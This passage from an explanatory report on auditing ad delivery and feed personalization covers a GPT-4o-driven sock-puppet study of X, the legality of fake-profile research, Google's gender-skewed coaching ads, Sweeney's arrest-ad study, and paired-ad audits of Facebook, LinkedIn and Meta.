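GPT-4o does not behave exactly like the people it imitates. The researchers argue that this matters little when they compare a persona with itself, because both groups have the same bias and subtracting one from the other removes it. They state this without qualification early in the paper, but in their discussion of limitations they say only that an "additive" bias cancels.

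The qualification is essential, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose X initially shows 10 angry posts in every 100 to a young user's account and 12 to an otherwise identical account with an older user. If GPT-4o's behavior adds five angry posts to each feed, the totals are 15 and 17. The gap is still two, so the bias from GPT-4o cancels out when the feeds are compared.

Suppose GPT-4o reads the replies to every angry post, and X responds by showing 50 percent more of them each day. After two days the younger account gets 22.5 angry posts and the older one 27, a gap of 4.5. If a real person's reactions raised the number by only 10 percent a day, the feeds would contain 12.1 and 14.5, a gap of 2.4. GPT-4o's bias toward angry posts was the same in both test accounts, but it nearly doubled the measured effect of age.

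The simulated users in this design follow a fixed rule, but their behavior varies because the rule responds to posts and the posts differ. An early difference in the feed leads to different reactions, which lead to further differences in the feed. The experiment therefore measures the total effect of displaying an older age, including everything that follows from it. The formula for Δ is consistent with this, since the researchers define it as an average over the histories each condition produces. The direct effect would be the difference in how X treats two users of different ages with identical histories.

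The reported engagement rates were similar in every condition, with accounts engaging with between 62.5 and 63.7 percent of posts. This rules out one group having become much more active, but the groups may still have engaged with different posts.

A researcher could get closer to the direct effect by comparing the first posts that X serves, before the accounts have reacted to anything. That still would not isolate the direct effect here, because each account began by choosing whom to follow from a list suggested by X, and X may suggest different people to older users. These suggestions could also hide an effect in the second analysis, which used the difference between the For You and Following feeds. If age or gender changed both feeds equally through the suggestions, the subtraction would remove the change.

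The total effect is the right thing to measure for many purposes, since real users react to their feeds too. But its size depends on how realistically GPT-4o reacts, and the argument about canceling was supposed to make that realism unimportant.

### How closely the accounts resemble real users

GPT-4o behaved strangely compared with ordinary users. It opened the replies to 57 percent of the posts it saw, ignored 37 percent and liked 6 percent. It followed an author 13 times in nearly a quarter of a million decisions. Its instructions were to react to at least one post in five, but the software sent each post as a separate request, so the model had no memory of its earlier reactions and could not track whether it was meeting that rate. Earlier posts also could not affect its decisions in the way they affect a person who gets bored with a topic or remembers an argument from the day before.

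The researchers reply that the method needs only a fixed rule and enough realism for X to personalize the feed, not a faithful copy of a human being. That is a fair defense of the claim that X responded to a displayed age at all, but a weaker defense of any particular number.

All the accounts on both platforms were new, so a birth date or a name may have had more influence than it does for an established user. Each TikTok account also had only one interest and used the desktop website, where ad labels sometimes differ from those in the app.

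*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that details that seem minor, such as session length and account settings, can also change an audit's conclusions. TikTok's own explanations of why it shows a video are not a reliable check. In one study the paper cites, TikTok said it was showing 34 percent of the videos because the user had commented on similar ones, but the accounts had never commented on anything.

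A social media platform can lock the accounts of suspected bots as well as limit what they see. On X, the average account was active for 13 of the 24 days, and fewer than one in ten were active for 21 days or more. Among accounts that started, the researchers found no sign that those in any condition lost more time than those in another.

Losses at registration varied more between conditions. Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 with unchanged details were registered, compared with 209 with a changed age, 207 with a changed gender and 191 with a changed location. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time. The researchers argue that failed registrations cannot bias the results, because all the accounts in a group follow the same rule and are interchangeable. The accounts do behave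 alike, but they have different names, birth dates and connections. If X rejects the accounts it finds most suspicious, it may also treat those that barely passed differently from the rest, and some groups may contain more of them.

### Permission, the law and who pays

Social media platforms generally forbid fake accounts in their terms of service, so anyone who runs a profile test there probably breaks their contract with the platform. In the United States, it was unclear for years whether this was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer "without authorization".

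In 2016, a group of academics went to court over the right to run such tests. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Barr*, they planned to give employment websites false information to test for race and gender discrimination, and argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech. An earlier ruling in the case, vLex's *Sandvig v. Sessions*, compares these tests to the long-established method of sending two people who differ in one protected trait to apply for the same house or job.

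In 2020 the court decided that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the act, according to a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. It therefore dismissed the suit as moot and never ruled on free speech, as *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* points out on Eric Goldman's blog. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) adds that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. The X study misdates the decision to 2018 and says it allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms for research, which overstates the ruling because the court did not give anyone permission to break a contract.

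The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people entitled to use a computer system do not break this law by using it for a purpose the owner dislikes. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, argue that much of the remaining criminal risk comes from laws against fraud, which researchers rarely think about. The broadest is the federal wire fraud statute. A prosecutor has to show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would deprive the victim of money or property if it succeeded.

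A profile test involves deception and the internet. It may also involve property, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a company's confidential business information can count as property. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a researcher used false accounts to obtain secrets about how a platform chooses ads. It is also unclear how the law applies when the party deceived is a computer rather than a person.

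Researchers have some good answers to an accusation of fraud. In a case about undercover television reporters, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim partly because the only "scheme" was to expose bad practices. The earlier *Sandvig* ruling recognized a free-speech interest in harmlessly misrepresenting one's identity to a website. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that free speech does not protect fraud, and it is unsettled whether a profile test counts as fraud or as protected speech. Xiao and colleagues worry most about research that embarrasses officials, since those officials may be able to bring charges. They also point out that the risk is much greater for a graduate student on a visa than for a tenured professor.

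Researchers are more likely to be sued by a platform for breach of contract than to be prosecuted, though some courts have found that platforms could recover little or nothing in such cases. Platforms can also close the accounts without going to court. Facebook's owner, Meta, suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson and other researchers at New York University who had collected data on how it handled political ads. In Europe, the TikTok researchers say a DSA provision on access to platform data permits their bots despite TikTok's terms.

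A profile test burdens people who never agreed to it, whether or not it is legal. Xiao and colleagues suggest that deception is justified only if less deceptive methods would not work, the knowledge is valuable enough, and bystanders suffer little or no harm. In an ad test, the most obvious bystanders are advertisers. The 2015 experiments may have cost them about $400 in total, or about two cents per profile. This is a very small cost for the chance of finding that women are missing out on job ads.

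On social media, the harm from profile tests is harder to measure in dollars. GPT-4o liked posts 14,095 times during the X study, and each like was a false sign of a person's approval to the post's author, other readers and X's algorithm. The researchers limited the harm by never letting the accounts post. The TikTok team used few accounts, partly for the same reason, so it had only one minor and one adult account for each interest.

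## Why a profile test cannot say who caused the difference

In May 2014, setting a profile's gender to female made the profile much less likely to receive an ad for executive coaching. The experiment did not show whose decision caused the difference. Datta and colleagues were unsure whether later work could determine this, because outsiders cannot observe the interactions between Google and its advertisers.

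### The possible causes

In their 2018 paper, Datta and colleagues sorted the possible causes in two ways. The first is by who supplied the input that led to the gap.

| Who | What could have happened |
|---|---|
| Google alone | Someone at Google set the system to show the ad less often to women, perhaps expecting it to appeal more to men |
| The advertiser | The Barrett Group asked for men, or for traits that go with being male, and Google followed the request |
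| Rival advertisers | Other companies paid more to reach women and outbid the coaching ad |
| Other consumers | Google's system learned from the clicks of earlier users that men and women respond differently to ads |
| Several of these | For example, the Barrett Group asked for high earners while rivals paid more for women |

A Google employee could have caused the gap by intervening manually, and the paper cites research showing that people do a good deal of curation by hand even in search engines. A programming error or a hacker could also have caused it.

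Other consumers' clicks could explain the difference in several ways. Men may click on the coaching ad more often than women do, but women could also miss the ad when both groups click on it equally often. Suppose everyone clicks on the coaching ad once in 100 showings, while a rival ad with the same bid gets 0.8 clicks per 100 showings from men and 1.2 from women. Men then see the coaching ad and women see the rival ad.

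The researchers did not list the simulated users as a possible cause. A profile did declare a gender, but counting that as a cause would suggest that a woman who states her gender is partly responsible for how the system treats her.

The other way to sort the choice is by how it relates to gender. An advertiser could select men outright. It could select a proxy for gender, such as an interest in a sport that mostly men follow, to reach men without appearing to. Datta and colleagues call this "masking". It could select a trait, such as a high salary, that it knows is more common among men but wants for another reason. Or it could select traits without knowing of any connection with gender, since a combination of traits that look neutral may be correlated with gender.

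One advertiser may target high earners to keep women out of the audience, while another may target them because they have money to spend. Both choose the same setting and reach the same audience, so they differ only in what they knew and wanted. No measurement of ads can distinguish them. Even someone who could see the campaign's settings would need emails or testimony about why they were chosen.

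### Google and its advertisers as one system

Because outsiders cannot hold advertisers' bids fixed, Tschantz and colleagues treated Google and its advertisers as a single composite system. The drawback is that a result applies only to Google and its advertisers together. The researchers had also considered counting the advertisers' inputs as sensitive information, along with gender. The test would then have looked for an effect of either one, which would be of little interest because advertisers are already known to influence ads.

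In simplified notation, let f(g, b) be the ad that Google's system chooses for a user of gender g when advertisers send it the inputs b. Google's system on its own ignores gender if

f(female, b) = f(male, b) for every b

But advertisers may send different inputs for men and women, so b depends on g. The experiment therefore compares

f(female, b(female)) with f(male, b(male))

The ads shown to women and men can differ even if Google's rule for choosing them, f, ignores gender completely. For example, Google might notify advertisers that a slot has opened on a woman's screen and invite bids. A shoe shop bids $3, though it would have bid $1 for a man. Google applies the same rule to everyone, which is that the highest bid wins. The ads still differ by gender because Google told the shop the user's gender and the shop used it to set its bid. This is a known difficulty in computer security,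 where a component can satisfy noninterference on its own and still be part of a system that violates it.

Whether a difference counts as Google's or the advertiser's also depends on where the rule is stored. Suppose the shoe shop enters both prices in advance, $1 for men and $3 for women. The shop's input is now the same whoever is looking at the page, and Google's software picks the $3 price when the viewer is a woman. By the definition above, Google's system now responds to gender, although the shop has made the same decision as before. So even a perfect test of Google's software in isolation would not show who had decided to treat women differently.

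### Three mechanisms with the same result

An example auction with invented figures illustrates the problem. The coaching ad competes with one other ad for two slots, one on a man's screen and one on a woman's. An ad's score is its bid times its predicted click rate, which is 1 percent unless stated otherwise.

- **Exclusion:** the coaching ad bids $2 and the rival bids $1 for everyone, but the coaching company excludes women.
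- **Rival's bid:** the coaching ad bids $2 for everyone. The rival bids $1 for men and $3 for women.
- **Prediction:** the coaching ad bids $2 and the rival $1.50 for everyone, but the platform predicts a click rate for the coaching ad of 1 percent for men and 0.5 percent for women.

| Mechanism | Coaching ad, man | Rival, man | Coaching ad, woman | Rival, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cents | not in the auction | 1.0 cents |
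| Rival's bid | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cents | 2.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Prediction | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | 1.0 cents | 1.5 cents |

The man sees the coaching ad and the woman sees the rival's in all three cases. A profile test records the ads but not the scores, so the lists of ads, the classifier's accuracy and the p-value would be identical under each mechanism, however many profiles the test uses.

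Even the coaching company would have trouble finding out, by changing its own bid, whether the rival's bid or the prediction caused the difference. In both cases it would begin to reach women once it bid more than $3 for them. The amount it has to beat is $3 if the cause is the rival's bid, and 1.5 cents ($3 times 0.5 percent) if the cause is the prediction.

The real gap was less complete than the one in the example, which provides a little evidence about the cause. In May, 60 of the 500 female profiles received the main coaching ad. None would have received it if the Barrett Group had excluded women throughout and Google had applied both the exclusion and the gender settings correctly. Bids and predictions explain a partial gap more easily, because the competing ads change from one slot to the next. But the Barrett Group could also have caused a partial gap by excluding women for part of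 the 45 hours, running one campaign for men and another for everyone, or bidding less for women without excluding them.

In July, when the ad had almost disappeared, all 15 profiles that received it were male. This could be chance, even though it looks more like exclusion. In May, 87 percent of the profiles that received the ad were male, and at that rate 15 recipients would all be male about one time in eight.

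### The replies of Google and the Barrett Group

The researchers told Google about their findings in late 2014 and got no official response, according to MIT Technology Review's *Probing the Dark Side of Google's Ad-Targeting System* (2015). But Andrea Faville, a Google spokeswoman, told the magazine that advertisers can choose their audience and that Google has policies on which interest-based ads it allows. She did not say that the Barrett Group had chosen men. According to The Independent, Google also cautioned that an advertiser might have limited the ad to certain users or websites.

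Google gave the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette a different possible explanation, which matches the rival's-bid mechanism. According to Carnegie Mellon University's project page, the company said women might have seen a greater variety of ads overall because advertisers generally target women more.

Both groups collected their ads from the Times of India, so a choice of websites cannot explain the gap. The published counts give little support to the suggestion about variety. In the May test, the female profiles saw 545 different ads and the male profiles 533, a difference of about 2 percent. In three of the other four gender tests, the male profiles saw a greater variety of ads.

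Rivals could still have outbid the coaching ad without adding to the variety. But if one large advertiser had done so, its ad would probably have been among the strongest signs of a female profile. The female profiles received 1,534 fewer coaching ads than the male ones, while the five ads that the classifier linked most strongly to women appeared only 186 more times to women than to men. Many different ads probably filled the remaining slots. That could mean many rivals were each paying slightly more for women, but it could also result from exclusion or a low prediction, since either would leave the slots to whichever ad came next.

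Advertisers can have a commercial reason to pay more to show ads to women. *Algorithmic Bias?*, by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, found in data from an online retailer that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something. This makes Google's suggestion plausible in general, but only the bids from May 2014 could show whether it was true of the coaching ad. Google, which ran the auctions, told reporters that it was still examining the methodology of the coaching-ad study.

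The Barrett Group's president, Waffles Pi Natusch, told the Post-Gazette that he was not sure why the ads had gone so heavily to men, but that some of the company's preferences might have pushed Google's algorithms that way. The company generally looked for people over 45 with executive experience who earned more than $100,000 a year. Datta and colleagues report in their 2018 paper that the company denied targeting by gender.

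### What the design does rule out

Executives who earn that much are more often men, which makes Natusch's explanation sound natural, but the profiles had no salaries or careers. They started out the same and browsed the same way, so nothing in their behavior could have made the male profiles look older, richer or more experienced. Remarketing alone cannot explain the gap either, since any site that recognized a male visitor from an earlier visit would have recognized a female one too.

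If the company's preferences caused the gap, Google's system must have inferred the missing traits from the gender setting. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 percent of the men and 6 percent of the women among real users earn more than $100,000. A system with no other information would rate a blank male profile as twice as likely to be a high earner as a blank female one. An advertiser who asked for high earners could then reach a mostly male audience. Datta and colleagues make the general point that any such correlation had to come from real consumers, whose patterns Google then applied to the simulated ones.

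In that case the Barrett Group could have been telling the truth, and the simulated women would still have missed the ad because of their gender. The effect on real women might also have been smaller, because if a woman has spent years reading about corporate boards, her browsing history is better evidence of her job than her gender is.

A researcher could test whether guesses about pay and seniority explain the gap by giving every profile the same strong signs of being a well-paid executive over 45 and varying only the gender. If the gap disappeared, those guesses would become a likely explanation. If it remained, they would become less likely, but the researcher would still not know whether the advertiser, a rival or Google's predictions had caused the gap.

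The design also shows that the information about gender came from Google. Advertisers can bring their own data about people's browsing, as MIT Technology Review points out, but an outside company tracking the profiles would have seen the same 100 visits for each one. Only the entry on Google's settings page distinguished men from women, so Google's system either used that entry or passed it on, whoever acted on it. This supports the 2018 paper's view that Google always plays some role.

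The Independent went too far when it reasoned that, because the profiles were identical apart from gender, either advertisers had asked for men or some bias had entered Google's system. The identical profiles rule out differences in the users' histories, but a rival advertiser could still have caused the result by paying more to show ads to women.

### The researchers' own ad campaigns

In late 2017, members of the team posed as advertisers to find out what Google would allow. According to Carnegie Mellon University's project page, they were able to target employment and housing ads by gender and to exclude a gender. The 2018 paper concludes that Google's review of new ads apparently did not screen out job-related ads that explicitly targeted one gender.

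Google itself had predicted a skew for the team's housing ad, which used interests as a proxy for being male. It estimated the ad's potential reach at 1 to 5 billion for women and 5 to 10 billion for men. These figures presumably count possible showings rather than people, since there are fewer than 5 billion men in the world. An advertiser who chose the same interests without considering gender could have learned of the skew from this estimate, though few advertisers may check it.

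These trials show that an advertiser's choice could realistically explain the 2014 gap, but they cannot show that the Barrett Group made such a choice. They also took place more than three years later. A proxy based on interests works best on real users, because their browsing differs. It could have separated the 2014 test profiles only if Google's system had assigned them different interests because of their gender setting.

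Google's written rules do not reliably show what advertisers did. In 2021, Google acknowledged to The Markup that a checkbox for users of "unknown gender" had effectively let advertisers discriminate by gender, even though its policies prohibited excluding people for being transgender or gender nonconforming.

### An earlier case: names and arrest records

A study of race had already faced the same difficulty. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined the ads that appear beside search results for people's names. Sweeney chose first names given mostly to Black or mostly to white American babies, found real people with those names, and searched for more than 2,000 full names on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's ads.

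Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some offered information about the person in neutral terms, while others used the word "arrest" next to the person's name. Sweeney reports that searches for people named DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine brought up ads suggesting an arrest 81 to 86 percent of the time on one site and 92 to 95 percent on the other. For people named Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23 to 29 percent of searches on one site and 0 to 60 percent on the other.

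Across all the names on the Reuters site, the difference was smaller than in those examples. A Black-identifying name was 25 percent more likely to get an ad suggesting an arrest. About 60 percent of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-identifying names used the word "arrest", compared with 48 percent for white-identifying names. Sweeney put the probability that chance alone explained the data at less than 0.1 percent, as Salon (2013) reports. She used a chi-squared test, so this figure may overstate the evidence.

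In this study, race was a feature of the name searched, not of the person searching. The person who could be harmed is someone like a job applicant whose prospective employer looks up the name and sees an ad about an arrest. The ads appeared whether or not the company's database held an arrest record for that name, which rules out the innocent explanation that the wording simply reflected who had a record.

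Both companies denied responsibility in statements to Technology Review, and the AI Incident Database has preserved those statements. Google said its advertising system did no racial profiling and that advertisers decide which keywords trigger their ads. Instant Checkmate said it had never engaged in racial profiling on Google. It also told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names.

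Sweeney suggested how both denials could be true. An advertiser can supply several texts for the same search, and Google's system learns which one gets more clicks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the neutral text gets 10 clicks per 1,000 showings for every name, while the arrest text gets 12 for Black-identifying names and 8 for white-identifying ones. Google shows the two texts equally often at first, but as clicks come in, it shows the arrest text more often for DeShawn and the neutral text more often for Geoffrey. The system has learned this difference from users' clicks, without either company entering anything about race.

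The name Dustin is an exception that fits this account fairly well. Parents give it mostly to white babies, yet it got ads suggesting an arrest 81 percent of the time on one site and 100 percent on the other. A system that learns separately for each name could easily produce such an outlier, whereas an advertiser with a list of Black-identifying names would have little reason to include Dustin. But an advertiser could also have made an odd list, and a single name is weak evidence.

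Someone could test part of Instant Checkmate's account by comparing Black-identifying and white-identifying first names that share a last name. If the company had supplied the same texts for both and the ads still differed, its choice of wording could not explain the difference. The test would still rely on the company's word about which texts it had supplied. Sweeney left open the question of who was responsible. She had measured what appeared on the page, and the clicks and ad texts that could have answered the question were in the two companies' records.

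### Shared blame, or none

In their 2015 paper, Datta and colleagues say whom they would blame if they knew the cause. They would blame both companies if Google had made it easy for the Barrett Group to discriminate. They would blame only the Barrett Group if it had used proxies to get around Google's efforts to prevent discrimination, and only Google if Google had aimed the ad at men on its own initiative. They thought it more likely that Google had lost control of a huge automated system, but this was a guess that their data could not test.

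Under some of the mechanisms, it is hard to find anyone who did something wrong. A shoe shop that pays more to reach women is trying to sell shoes, and probably doesn't know that a coaching company wants the same ad slot. A woman who ignores an ad for executive coaching isn't deciding for other women, but the system adds up such choices and uses them to decide what the next woman sees. Because few women hold executive jobs, women may ignore the coaching ad more often than men do. If they do, the system carries the effects of past discrimination into new decisions.

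The researchers object to the outcome whether or not anyone is at fault. A woman looking for an executive job in May 2014 lost the same opportunity whether the Barrett Group had excluded her, a shoe shop had outbid it, or Google's system had underestimated her interest. This is a convincing argument that the outcome was harmful, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

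The case for blaming nobody also gets weaker with time. Google may not have known about the gap in May 2014, but the researchers told it a few months later. They argue that Google and the advertiser each have enough information to audit the other with AdFisher. This is clearly true of Google, which can run the profiles and then look up the bids and predictions. The Barrett Group could check whether there was a gap that its own settings did not explain, but it would not know whether rivals or predictions were responsible. Anupam Datta told MIT Technology Review that even the companies that run ad networks have a poor idea of what their systems infer about people. His group had begun working with Microsoft on a version of AdFisher that the company could use internally on Bing, its search engine.

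The remedy depends on the cause, though the harm may not. In the example with three mechanisms, a ban on excluding women would get the coaching ad shown to the woman only if exclusion had kept it from her. The ban would not change the rival's $3 bid or the platform's estimate of 0.5 percent.

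## Buying ads to isolate the platform's choices

A researcher who buys an ad chooses its targeting. If the ad is open to both men and women but reaches far more men, the advertiser did not cause the gap by excluding women. The researcher still has to separate the platform's predictions from other influences on delivery, such as rivals' bids and how many men and women are online.

### A single ad open to men and women

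For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad about careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM) in 191 countries. Both men and women were eligible to see it. About 20 percent more men than women saw it, and women aged 25 to 34 were 40 percent less likely to see it than men of the same age.

Women clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men did, so a lack of interest among women is a poor explanation for why more men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that competition from other advertisers had kept the ad from reaching more women. Younger women cost more to reach, so a system that tries to get the most for an advertiser's money will favor men. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, women cost more to reach because they generally make more of a household's purchasing decisions. Tucker told the magazine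 that the same problem would affect ads for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

Lambrecht and Tucker's suggestion was plausible, but they could not see rivals' bids. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested it in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by running the same Facebook ad to the same target audience with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. If women cost more to reach, an advertiser with a small budget should lose more of the auctions for them. As predicted, men made up over 55 percent of the viewers at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones.

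A skew in who sees any single ad could therefore come from prices, the platform's predictions, or both.

### Two ads that face the same rivals

Ali and colleagues dealt with this by buying pairs of ads with the same audience, budget and timing but different content. If rivals are paying more for women that day, or few women are online, both ads should reach fewer women. The researcher therefore compares the two ads with each other rather than expecting either to reach equal numbers of men and women.

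Three mechanisms could have produced the gap in the coaching ads. Paired ads rule out exclusion, because the researcher sets the targeting. They also largely rule out a rival's higher bid for women, because both ads face the same rival bids. The remaining mechanism is the platform's response to the content of each ad, including the click rates it predicts.

The usual test for a difference is the two-proportion z-test. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women among the n₁ and n₂ viewers of the two ads, and p is the share among all the viewers together, then

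z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is the size of the gap that chance typically produces. Suppose 60 percent of one ad's 1,000 viewers are women, and 50 percent of the other ad's 1,000 viewers are women. Then p is 0.55, the denominator is about 0.022, and z is 0.10 / 0.022, or about 4.5. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries. With only 100 viewers per ad, the same percentages give a z of 1.4, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96.

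The z-test treats every viewer as an independent observation, which was also a problem in profile tests. The researcher assigned content to only two ads, even though 2,000 people saw them. If a few women happen to click on one ad in its first hour, the platform may show it to more women for the rest of the day, and the test will count the effect of those few clicks as hundreds of independent observations. Repeating the pair with new audiences reduces this risk, since the same chance pattern is unlikely to occur every time.

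Rival advertisers may also affect the two ads unequally. In an invented example, both ads bid $2 per click, and the platform predicts click rates of 1 percent for the first ad and 2 percent for the second, for men and women alike. The ads therefore score 2 and 4 cents. The highest-scoring rival scores 1 cent when the viewer is a man and 3 cents when the viewer is a woman, so the second ad reaches both men and women while the first reaches only men. The paired ads show a skew even though no prediction depends on gender. Automatic bidding may reduce this problem by raising the weaker ad's bids until it spends its budget, but outsiders can't check how well that works. The problem matters most when the measured skew is small.

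### What Facebook read in an image

In one of their first tests, Ali and colleagues ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics. Over 75 percent of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and over 90 percent of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. To learn which part of the ads mattered, the researchers reduced both to a link and a blank image, then restored the other parts step by step. With only the links, men made up 48 percent of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40 percent of the cosmetics ad's. Adding the text and headline changed little, but adding the image made the gap much wider.

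This gap was there from the start of each run, which suggests that viewers' clicks did not cause it. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

A further experiment ruled out viewers' reactions as a cause. The researchers chose five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made a 98 percent transparent copy of each. The copies looked like blank white squares on a screen, but the files still contained the picture data. All the ads had the same headline, text and link.

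When the ads targeted all US adults, men made up about 58 percent of the people who saw the "male" pictures and 44 percent of those who saw the "female" ones. In a smaller audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43 and 39 percent. The transparent copies reached much the same mix of people as the visible originals. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the image files and used the result to choose who saw the ads.

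### Job and housing ads

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of jobs, from artificial intelligence developer to janitor. They ran each ad with five images. Four showed a person, each with a different combination of race and gender, and the fifth showed nobody. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours with the same target audience and budget.

Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used location as a proxy. North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's race. The researchers uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from other parts. If Facebook reported a viewer in Raleigh, for example, that person was presumably one of the white voters. About 10 percent of the showings were outside the chosen areas, and they excluded these.

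| Job advertised | Who saw the ads |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |

These gaps are far larger than the shift of about ten percentage points from changing the budget, so differences in exposure to rivals' prices are very unlikely to explain them.

The housing ads show why an ad's audience has to be compared with that of a generic ad. Some housing ads reached an audience that was 72 percent Black, but a generic ad that linked to Google's home page and ran at the same time reached a similar audience. Ads for cheap houses for sale differed, with an audience that was only 51 percent Black. The researchers ran every housing ad twice, switching which areas supplied the Black voters and which the white ones, so that a local taste for cheap houses would not be mistaken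 for an effect of race.

The study shows that an advertiser who asks to reach everyone can get an audience that is 90% men. It does not establish how job ads in general reach people, since other lumber companies may use different pictures and wording.

### Separating skew from qualifications

Facebook could have defended the lumber ads by arguing that more men than women are qualified for the work. US employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements, so this defense could matter in court. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test where this defense would not apply, by pairing real openings that required similar qualifications but came from employers with different proportions of men and women.

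| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical employees are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of these jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of these jobs at jewelry stores) |

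Someone who can deliver pizzas can usually deliver groceries. If Facebook considered only qualifications, the Domino's and Instacart ads should have reached the same mix of men and women.

The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. The ads used gender-neutral text and images, and each had a budget of $50. They tested each pair on three separate audiences. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so they used the location method again, with men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half.

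On Facebook, all nine tests showed a significant skew in the expected direction, with the Instacart, Netflix and Reeds ads reaching relatively more women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant skew, and the ninth showed a barely significant skew in the opposite direction from the one expected. One such result in nine tests could easily be chance.

The LinkedIn tests were less sensitive, however. LinkedIn hid the location of viewers in counties where two or fewer people had seen the ad, which removed 31 to 44 percent of the showings in the runs with reported figures. In one of those runs, 54 percent of the remaining showings of the Instacart ad were to women, compared with 49 percent for Domino's. That gap gives a z of only about 1.6 and would have needed to be about 6.5 points to reach significance. LinkedIn may therefore have had a small skew that the test missed, but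 evidently not one as large as Facebook's, where z was 11 or more for the sales jobs.

The researchers also tested whether the advertiser's objective was responsible for the skew. Their first tests used the "conversions" objective, which asks for people likely to act on the ad, such as by applying. Choosing it arguably asks the platform to predict who will respond. The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, which asks only for as many viewers as possible. The gaps became smaller, but at least two of the three tests for each job still showed a significant skew. The objective probably contributed to the skew but was not its only source.

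The experiment shows that qualifications cannot justify the skew, but Facebook's predictions may still have been correct. Men and women who are equally qualified for a job may not be equally interested in it. More women than men may want to work for Instacart, perhaps because of its hours.

### Ads for colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same idea to race. Black students make up 25 percent of enrollment at for-profit colleges in the US, compared with 14 percent at public colleges. Critics have accused for-profit colleges of targeting racial minorities in their recruitment. Graduates of these colleges often end up with more debt and lower earnings, so the disadvantaged group may be the one that sees their ads more often.

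The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 percent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7 percent are. The ads ran on Meta's platform between April 2023 and April 2024. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina.

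The first ads used a logo or a campus photo and near-identical text. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black viewers, and the difference was significant in five. In one test of the Strayer pair, the gap was 7 percentage points. The researchers then switched to ads like the colleges' own, with a Black student's face for the for-profit college and a white student's for the public one. With these ads, the gap in a test of the Strayer pair was 11 points, and all three pairs showed a significant skew.

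A third set of tests used private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's. The gap was significant for two of the three universities.

Imana and colleagues conclude that market forces cannot explain these results, because those forces affected both ads equally. This is a little too strong, since the gaps are small enough that unequal competition from other advertisers could have contributed. If other advertisers were paying more for white viewers and the for-profit ad was less attractive to everyone, it could have lost more auctions for white viewers than the other ad did. But this would have had to happen for every pair of ads, and it does not easily explain why adding students' faces widened the gaps. More likely, Meta's system associated the colleges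 with race.

The two colleges in a pair also differ in ways the researchers could not control. A viewer may know one of them from friends, family or earlier advertising, and the ads linked to different websites. The researchers reduced the influence of family ties by choosing colleges that were neither elite nor in North Carolina. As with the job ads, a real difference in interest is still possible.

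### How Meta's Variance Reduction System changes delivery

By the time the college ads ran, Meta had begun to adjust the delivery of some other kinds of ads. It built its Variance Reduction System under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice and began using it on housing ads in January 2023. Meta extended the system to job and credit ads later that year, but not to education ads.

The system compares two sets of percentages. The first describes the people who could have seen the ad, weighted by how many ads of any kind Meta has shown them in the past 30 days. The second describes the showings of this particular ad. Meta calls the difference "variance", which is not the usual statistical meaning of the word:

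variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but men get 40 percent of the showings and women get 60 percent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares.

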